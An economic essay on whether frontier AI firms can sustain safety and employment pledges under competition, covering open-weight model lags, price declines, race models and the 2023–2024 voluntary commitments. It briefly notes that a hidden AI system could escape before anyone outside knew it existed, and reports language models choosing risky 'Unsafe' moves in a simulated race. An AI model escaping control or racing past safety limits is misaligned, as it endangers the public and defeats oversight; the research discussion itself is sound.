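Trucking companies once shared with their workers the extra profits they made from limited competition. From 1935, a company usually needed a license from the Interstate Commerce Commission to carry freight between states, and existing truckers could object to its application. Trucking companies also set rates together, which Congress exempted from antitrust law in 1948. The Teamsters union could then bargain for high wages without putting any one company at much of a disadvantage, because its rivals paid them too and new companies had trouble entering the industry. The commission began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, and Congress opened the industry much further in 1980. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled within a decade.

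In *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, Rose (1987) used trucking deregulation to test whether union drivers had been receiving part of the industry's rents. If they had, their wages should have fallen once competition reduced those rents. If their higher pay only reflected skill or difficult working conditions, deregulation should have made little difference. Rose compared union and nonunion drivers' wages before and after deregulation, and also looked at truck drivers outside the regulated industry.

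After deregulation, the premium that union drivers earned over nonunion drivers fell from 50 percent to less than 30 percent. Rose estimated that union workers lost a total of $950 million to $1.6 billion a year and concluded that they had been getting more than two-thirds of the industry's rents. Neither nonunion drivers nor drivers outside regulated trucking seemed to have received a significant share.

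Hirsch (1993), in *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*, later used monthly government surveys from 1983 to 1990 and found a somewhat smaller fall in the union premium, from about 49 percent in the 1970s to 35 percent or less in the 1980s. When Hirsch followed individual drivers over time, the premium was much smaller. This suggests that part of the gap between union and nonunion pay came from differences between the drivers or their jobs rather than from rent.

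The number of drivers the bargain covered fell more sharply than their pay. According to Hirsch, union membership in the formerly regulated part of the industry dropped from about 60 percent of drivers in the 1970s to about 25 percent by 1990. *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry* used data from trucking companies instead of household surveys and found that deregulation had very little effect on average pay at the unionized companies that survived, but many did not survive. AI companies could likewise honor an employment pledge in full while their share of the market, and therefore the number of workers the pledge protected, kept shrinking.

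The union premium also lasted better where entry was harder. A company that carries full truckloads needs little more than a truck and a driver, and both the premium and union membership fell sharply in that business. A company that combines small shipments from many customers needs a network of terminals, and in that business the premium held up and union membership fell slowly. Whether AI is more like the first business or the second depends on how quickly and cheaply outsiders can match a frontier model.

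### How close the outsiders are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight release and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed and no open-weight model had beaten it. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap has gone up and down over the years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

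Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, a gap about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in that area, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

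The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the private tests may be closer to what customers experience. If so, frontier models have a larger advantage than the public scores suggest. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. That would make their technical lead longer, but they can't charge customers a premium for unreleased models.

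Prices give a rough idea of what the lead is worth. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model in September was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60 percent as much, the same ratio as the $6 and $10 in the example. A customer who pays the higher price presumably thinks the better model is worth the extra money. But these are list prices per token, the small unit of text AI companies charge for, and two models may need very different numbers of tokens to finish the same job.

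Much of the premium probably comes from the hardest work. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, measured by the time a person would need, and that either kind would do for tasks of less than eight hours. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, says that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but that costs drop dramatically once an open model can do a given task. The best closed models then make more valuable tasks possible, and the open models have to catch up again. So a frontier firm can keep earning a premium, but only if it keeps improving its models.

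This makes promises to delay especially damaging to the firms that keep them. A six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November would use up almost half of a 93-day lead, or about two-thirds of a 64-day lead, if the outsiders kept their current pace. They might slow down somewhat, since some open-weight models are trained on the output of closed ones. But a six-month pause at the frontier would probably give Moonshot and Z.ai time to catch up with anything now on sale, even if every frontier firm observed it.

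### The falling price of a fixed capability

Customers who don't need the newest model can wait for its abilities to become cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's research on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

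A price that falls 13-fold over a year at a steady rate drops by almost half each quarter, to about 53 percent of its previous level (1 divided by the fourth root of 13). The job that sold for $10 would sell for about $5.30 three months later. A firm whose running costs were still $6 would lose money on it even if it had no promise to pay for.

In practice its running costs would fall too. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the frontier companies are also making any given level of performance cheaper. In the formula, this keeps *c* from rising above *p*, but the premium still shrinks. If prices and costs fall at the same rate, the $4 premium on this job becomes $2.11 after three months, $1.11 after six and 58 cents after nine.

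A promise that costs a fixed $1 a job therefore takes up a quarter of the premium at first, nearly half after three months, 90 percent after six, and more than all of it by nine. A promise is easier to keep if its cost falls along with the cost of computing. If monitoring a job takes 20 percent as much computing power as doing it, the monitoring costs $1.20 at first and 63 cents three months later, which is 30 percent of the premium both times. A promised share of revenue scales this way too, but the cost of retraining a worker doesn't fall when computing gets cheaper. Rising sales can make up the difference, since a firm that sells twice as many jobs at half the premium collects the same total premium as before.

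It is uncertain how fast prices are falling. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to ten-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted posted prices across 3,208 models fell much more slowly, by about 52 percent a year. The table converts these yearly rates into shorter periods.

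| Estimate | Fall in three months | Fall in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, 13-fold a year | 47% | 72% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper estimate (10-fold a year) | 44% | 68% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower estimate (5-fold a year) | 33% | 55% |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted prices (52 percent a year) | 17% | 31% |

Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, which is the offer a frontier firm has to beat when a customer is willing to shop around. Zhu's index covers more of the market, including sellers that rarely change their prices. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason through a problem, which outweighed the lower price per token. Customers who pay for finished work may therefore have seen much less of the decline. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into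 training data also changed Zhu's estimate of the yearly price decline a great deal, though it hardly changed the ranking of models.

Epoch AI found that prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a new level of performance, by 66 percent a quarter, compared with 32 percent a quarter two years later. As a possible explanation, Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly be able to charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Rapid early improvements in running a new model could also produce this pattern.

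### Is the frontier a natural monopoly?

Outsiders would matter less if only one or two companies could ever afford to build the best models. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Few startups could raise money on that scale. But Amazon, the outsider that released Ergo, planned to spend the most, about $220 billion. A company that earns its money from cloud computing or online shopping can give away a model that a specialist AI company would have to sell.

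Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. This often happens when fixed costs are large and each additional sale costs little. A second railroad between two towns, for example, might double the cost of the track without adding many passengers.

In 2023, when OpenAI had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable AI models tended toward natural monopoly. Training a model was expensive but running it for another customer was cheap, the first company to succeed would have an advantage, and talent, data and computing power were scarce. They rejected a Google engineer's claim, in a leaked memo, that neither Google nor OpenAI had much protection from competition. But they expected intense competition among less capable models,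 including open-source ones.

Vipra and Korinek also saw a possible benefit for safety. A company with little competition would have less reason to rush out a product or skimp on safety research, and would itself bear more of the losses from an accident. But they didn't want to rely on this. They recommended keeping the market open to new competitors and regulating the most capable models somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety and quality.

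In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that the fixed cost has to be compared with the size of the market. They cite speculation that training GPT-5 might cost about $1 billion. Serving ChatGPT's users might cost about $5 billion, and Goldstein and Salib expected OpenAI to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. A market this large can support several companies that each pay for their own training.

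Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is about companies just behind the frontier. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics pointed out that this figure left out the research needed to work out how to train it. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods. They add that training costs halve about every eight months and that each further improvement at the frontier takes far more computing than the last, so a follower can get close for much less. They write that if the cost of laying railroad track had halved every eight months, a second railroad could soon have competed with the first.

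They also doubt that AI companies will benefit from network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. Social networks have this advantage, and AI companies might have a similar one if they needed customers' conversations to improve their models. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which depends more on well-designed problems than on customers. Customers also have different tastes, and some may pay for both Claude and ChatGPT because they like each for different work.

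Events since 2023 support Goldstein and Salib on the number of companies. Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI and at times passed it, and Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of both. Their comparison of costs is less convincing, because a frontier firm can't keep profiting from a single model. It has to pay for research, failed experiments, and the next model before outsiders catch up. Still, not all of the $740 billion is a cost of entry. Much of it buys computers to serve customers, and a new company can rent computing power instead of building data centers.

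The two sides agree that there are a few companies at the frontier and strong competition behind it. Whether the frontier companies can fund an implicit bargain depends heavily on how much customers will pay for the last few months of progress. If most of the valuable work needs the newest model, these companies can earn large rents even with outsiders close behind. But if a model a few months old is good enough for most work, only a small part of the market can pay for the bargain.

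AI companies could have very large revenues and still have little profit to share. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies that each take in $10 trillion a year, with competition holding their profit margins to around 1 percent. Each would make $100 billion in profit, but a pledge of 3 percent of revenue, the example rate used earlier, would cost it $300 billion. The companies could pay only by raising prices, and customers would then leave for outsiders unless the outsiders had to pay as well.

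The competition that makes the bargain fragile may be good for innovation. Goldstein and Salib think companies need some extra profit to reward them for advancing the frontier, and that rivals should then compete it away so that the leaders have to innovate again. A government that wanted a steady source of money for public promises would want the extra profit to last longer, and could prolong it by imposing costly rules on outsiders. This is one reason critics are suspicious of frontier firms that ask for regulation.

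### When an outsider accepts a limit

Outsiders sometimes take precautions that could lose them business. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent and made it less useful to companies that might have paid to use it to find weaknesses in their own software. Moonshot accepted this loss even though it had no agreement with the American companies. The loss seems to have been bearable, since Raschka found that Kimi still led all open-weight models in overall ability a month after its weights came out.

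The limit was modest, because the previous model had scored only 33 percent on the same test. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could also train Kimi further on hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which might undo the limit. Moonshot couldn't cut off people who misused a downloaded copy.

Moonshot's choice still makes it easier for the frontier firms to hold back similar skills, because fewer of their customers will leave to get them elsewhere. Other promises would be harder for an outsider to match. Most customers have no use for a model that can break into computers, but they care about price and how soon they can get a better model. An outsider that paid 3 percent of its revenue into a public fund, or joined a six-month pause, would give up some of the advantages that attract customers.

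## Safety standards when one accident would hurt every firm

Unlike revenue sharing, a safety standard can protect the frontier firms themselves from a disaster that would hurt them all. Whether this protection is enough reason for a firm to keep the standard depends mainly on how likely a disaster is and how much the firm could gain by moving faster than its rivals.

Economists model this as a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman started this line of work in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. In newer models, companies can see and respond to what their rivals do, so a company can hold back as long as the others do.

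### Two firms and a safety line

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms, each of which chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. We can measure capability in years of full-speed work. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If *g* is 0.5, safety researchers need two years to catch up with what a firm builds in one year at full speed.

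There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the level that safety research has reached, called the safety line here. Once the more advanced firm crosses it, a disaster becomes possible, and the hazard may rise the further that firm moves past the line. A hazard of 2 percent a year means roughly a 2 percent chance of disaster in the next year. Only the leader's distance past the line matters, so a firm that is catching up adds no danger. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

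Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a lower rate β. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profit by about 10 percent and lowers its rival's by about 6 percent. When both firms race, each firm's profit grows by the difference, about 4 percent a year.

Here, a firm that races moves at full speed whatever happens. When two pacing firms are level on the safety line, they move forward together at speed *g*, so neither crosses it. If one gets ahead, the other moves at full speed to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

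### When slowing down together pays

Suppose both firms start on the safety line, earn a profit of 1 a year and discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*. A profit that grows steadily forever is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. If the firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no danger, so pacing is worth

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow at the full rate, α − β, but a disaster could end them at any time. A constant hazard λ has the same effect as adding λ to the discount rate, so racing is worth

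*R* = 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good when the first denominator is no larger than the second:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β)

The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together. With *g* at 0.5 and α − β at 0.04, this is 2 percent a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing is worth 12.5 times a firm's current yearly profit. At the same rate, racing is worth 14.3 times that profit if the hazard is 1 percent, but only 11.1 times if it is 3 percent.

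If the hazard rises as the firms pull away from the safety line, Fudenberg and Koh keep the same condition but replace λ with an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

Faster safety research makes an agreement easier to keep because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises to 0.75, the cutoff falls to 1 percent. But if racing raised both firms' profits by 40 percent a year instead of 4, the cutoff with *g* at 0.5 would be 20 percent. AI companies may see their prospects as closer to the second case.

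The starting point also matters, because firms that have already crossed the safety line must stop and wait for safety research, and the danger continues while they wait. With a constant hazard of 3 percent and the other numbers above, both firms prefer a joint pause to racing only if safety research can catch up within about 2.6 years.

### When one firm defects

So far we have compared both firms pacing with both firms racing, but a firm might also try to race alone. In the basic model, each firm sees the other's progress immediately, so the rival starts racing as soon as a defector pulls ahead. The defector's lead stays close to zero, and it gains almost nothing from going first. Defecting amounts to choosing joint racing, so a firm that prefers joint pacing won't defect. The cutoff for pacing is therefore still (1 − *g*)(α − β) when a firm can defect alone.

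Below that cutoff, pacing can't last. A firm that races alone creates as much danger as two firms racing, and it earns at least as much as it would if both raced, because its rival never gets ahead.

A higher cutoff determines whether racing can last. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, on the safety line, and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to speed *g* for a year, it avoids a year of hazard but gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth. It loses the full benefit of its own progress, and its rival doesn't slow down in return. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 5 percent with these numbers.

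| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 2 percent a year | Racing only |
| 2 to 5 percent a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5 percent a year | Pacing only |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that will race regardless ends up only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced, but even that loss is enough to keep it racing. Executives who say they would slow down if their rivals did are describing a similar position.

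Cooperation between firms doesn't always make the public safer. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions, two firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing on the safety line.

### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh represent the secrecy around internal models by adding a delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races for *L* years while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the lead stops growing but doesn't shrink, so the defector keeps earning extra profit until a disaster happens.

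In the middle range of hazards, firms can therefore sustain pacing only up to a maximum delay. The table applies the formula with a discount rate of 10 percent, *g* set to 0.5 and a constant hazard. Joint racing raises profits by 4 percent a year in both columns, but in the second column each firm's progress takes far more business from its rival.

| Hazard a year | Longest delay if α = 0.10 and β = 0.06 | Longest delay if α = 0.50 and β = 0.46 |
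|---|---|---|
| 2.1 percent | 5 months | 3 weeks |
| 2.5 percent | 2.2 years | 3 months |
| 3 percent | 4.8 years | 6 months |
| 4 percent | 12.5 years | 1 year |

Secrecy does much more damage when customers switch easily to the better model. At a hazard of 3 percent, the firms in the first column could tolerate almost five years of secrecy, but those in the second only six months. Once the effective hazard reaches (1 − *g*)α, firms can sustain pacing with any delay, because even a hidden lead isn't worth the risk. Whatever the delay, the firms could still all race, so openness makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

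The model probably understates the problem, because in it a hidden AI system creates neither profit nor danger until its owner deploys it. A real one could escape, or thieves could copy it, before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

Faster detection can also discourage firms from stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and show that each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting, and can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. That equilibrium returns only if detection becomes faster still. Letting outside evaluators see internal models could shorten the delay in detection, but a small improvement might not be enough.

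### The prize for being first

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm earns a little more with each step forward. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, firms compete instead for the single commercial prize described earlier. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A firm that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. A catastrophe at any firm wipes out all of them.

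Consider a firm deciding whether to take one more month. The delay gives safety research more time, and if all *N* firms delayed, the total hazard would fall by an amount *V*. A firm that delays alone removes only its own part, *V*/*N*. It also gives up *r*, because its profits arrive a month later, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, because its chance of winning falls. Here κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Multiplying everything by *N* shows that the firm accepts the delay only if

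*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

If a rule slowed all the firms equally, none would fall behind and they would take the whole reduction in danger into account, so they would accept the delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*. The gap between the two conditions has a shared-risk part, (*N* − 1)*r*, and a prize part, κ(*N* − 1)π. The shared-risk part arises because each firm counts only its own share of the danger. The table gives Gan's figures for different numbers of firms, with the hurdles in percent a month.

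| Firms | Discounting | Shared-risk part | Prize part | Total hurdle | Computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

With three firms, a racing firm accepts a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much hazard as it would have to under a common rule. The racing firms finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would cut that chance to 6 percent, but it would do so by nearly halting capability research, which would delay the finish to 69 months. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance would still be 47 percent.

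The prize part's apparent dominance depends partly on Gan's assumptions. Gan set κ so that three racing firms would choose to spend half their computing power on capability, and took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from a measurement. The two parts also reinforce each other, so the prize's contribution depends on which part Gan removes first. Removing the prize first gives the figure of more than 90 percent cited earlier. Removing it second closes only 39 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, or 20 percent in the version where racing carries a 25 percent risk. In that version, the shared-risk part explains more of the gap on average.

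Another firm raises both parts of the hurdle, but Gan assumes in the table that it adds nothing to the industry's total danger when all firms work at the same pace. If each new firm adds its own danger, the prize part peaks at three firms, and each firm may slow down as more enter. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one firm to five. The four-firm result is less realistic because the firms devote 95 percent of their computing power to capability and 5 percent to safety, which leaves none for customers. This happens only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the firms' goals.

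In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and a disaster becomes more likely if one of them succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. In some versions of the model, mergers or ways for firms to commit themselves can improve matters.

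In Gan's model, open source has the opposite effect to adding firms, at least if every firm publishes its capability findings immediately. No firm can then get ahead, so the prize part disappears. The shared-risk part also disappears, because each firm's research changes the danger and the finish date for everyone in the same proportion. The firms therefore slow to the pace of a common rule. Today's open-weight releases fall well short of this ideal, because a company that releases a model months after building it has already had a head start, and it may keep its best research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings to speed up.

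In this model, a safety standard reduces the risk of catastrophe much less if it doesn't also limit speed. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every firm must devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing firms raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety requirement and a common limit on research, it would be 4 percent. One firm also achieves little by holding back alone. If it nearly stops capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

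Greater danger may not slow firms down if the winner takes nearly everything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a higher hazard favors pacing, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher hazard widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy early, even at an expected loss. A firm that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the danger whether or not it waits, but loses the prize if it waits. Sharing enough of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy early.

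### Accidents that customers notice

Most AI accidents are far smaller than the disasters in these models. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about a canceled booking and damage the agency's reputation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses like this agency. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for extra safety training. The businesses bear the losses from accidents, but the provider can charge more for a safer model.

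Competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents lowers its costs and takes customers from its rivals, which raises its own profit but adds little to the industry's. If firms coordinated their safety spending purely to raise profits, they would spend less. An agreement on common standards could therefore reduce safety if it set a ceiling, or if firms treated its minimum as all they had to do.

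The provider can have the opposite problem. Its safety training benefits every customer, but it negotiates its fee with each one separately and receives only part of the benefit. The customers might all gain by paying for more safety training, but no single negotiation would get them to do so. Tsoy finds that a legal safety minimum for either the provider or its customers never lowers total safety investment, though a very strict one could make the model unprofitable to sell or use.

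Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so these results shouldn't reassure anyone about a disaster that would mainly hurt people who aren't customers. They do suggest that frontier firms have less need for a shared promise about faults their customers can see and punish.

### People and language models in a simulated race

Theory assumes that companies calculate carefully, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment and 338 entered the main analysis. Each person played one of two companies in a technology race and chose each round between Safe, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead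 at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices paid more in each round, but they exposed the winner to a setback that would wipe out all of that player's earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. On average, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group.

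The researchers predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. A player's general willingness to take risks also did not predict Unsafe choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and about 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The 10 percent group's higher rate of Unsafe play was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

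The rules help explain why a large risk had so little effect. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect 27 each in the 60 percent group and 7 each in the 90 percent group. But against a player who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round game, that choice carried a 10 percent risk of a setback in the 90 percent group and a risk of less than 7 percent in the 60 percent group.

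The opponent's last choice mattered more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the opponent had chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

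The experiment didn't test whether people hold back to avoid a shared disaster, because each player's setbacks hurt only that player. It does suggest that one visible breach can lead to others.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and compared 420 of their records with 340 from the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People also differed from one another much more than most of the models varied from game to game. When the researchers sorted the games into 11 patterns of play, people used all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

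In games with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of players rose, but the payoffs changed too, so this isn't a clean test of Gan's prediction.

The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the main group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These games show more about how language models respond to prompts than about how an AI company would behave.

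### How far the assumptions hold

Fudenberg and Koh's main results in *Racing to Ruin* cover two firms. They argue that their upper limit on how far firms go before stopping also applies to larger groups, because a firm that stops can expect the others to see it and stop in turn. But this argument requires every firm to see every stop immediately. It could fail if several companies work in secret and one keeps racing unseen.

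The models also assume that firms know the hazard, but estimates of it vary widely. Gan's main scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months, which is a hazard of about 92 percent a year. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. If we spread 10 percent evenly over 20 years, the hazard is about 0.5 percent a year. With the illustrative cutoffs of 2 and 5 percent, pacing is the only stable outcome under the first estimate, and racing is the only one under the second.

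Disagreement between the firms about the hazard favors racing. Suppose one believes the hazard is 1 percent and its rival believes it is 4 percent. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would slow down if the first did too, but 4 percent is too low to make slowing down alone worthwhile, so it also races.

Another assumption is that a disaster destroys all of both firms' future profits. If it destroyed only a quarter of them, the hazard would have to be about four times as high, roughly 8 percent instead of 2, for pacing to be worthwhile. Many accidents that would be terrible for the public might destroy an even smaller share. But executives and employees would suffer from a catastrophe in ways that don't show up in profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they cared about the wider harm.

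The most serious omission may be outsiders. If the frontier firms slowed to half speed and the outsiders kept their old pace, the 93-day lead that Raschka measured would disappear in about six months. The outsiders would then cross the safety line. Since the danger depends on whoever is furthest ahead, the frontier firms would still be giving up profit but no longer reducing the risk.

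## The record of AI safety promises, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the frontier firms have made three main sets of safety promises to governments, and most have also published promises of their own. When the firms made these promises, there was no penalty for breaking them, so the firms' only reasons to keep them were their reputations and their rivals' example.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple signed the following July. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX, did not sign.

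The companies promised to let their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming). They agreed to share what they learned with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward people who reported security flaws. They also promised to help users identify AI-generated content, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, but no one had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

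Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies had kept their commitments. The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, one of which was whether the company took steps to protect children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

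The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. All six were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. That doesn't prove those 11 neglected security. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish what they did, and describing their defenses might help thieves. Some of the 11 also build few models of their own. A high score is also ambiguous, because a company may have done the same things without promising to.

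The lack of information is itself a problem for rivals. Seventeen months after the first companies signed, researchers who reviewed hundreds of documents still couldn't tell whether most of them protected their model weights properly. In the earlier example of slow detection, a promise survived if cheating was detected within 15 months (five quarters). A company that skimped on security could have gone unnoticed for longer than that.

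### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, along with France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes some of the open-weight models that compete with the frontier firms, so at least one competitor outside that group has made the same promise.

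Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguards could keep the risks that low, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This was much more demanding than the White House commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds, and again there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

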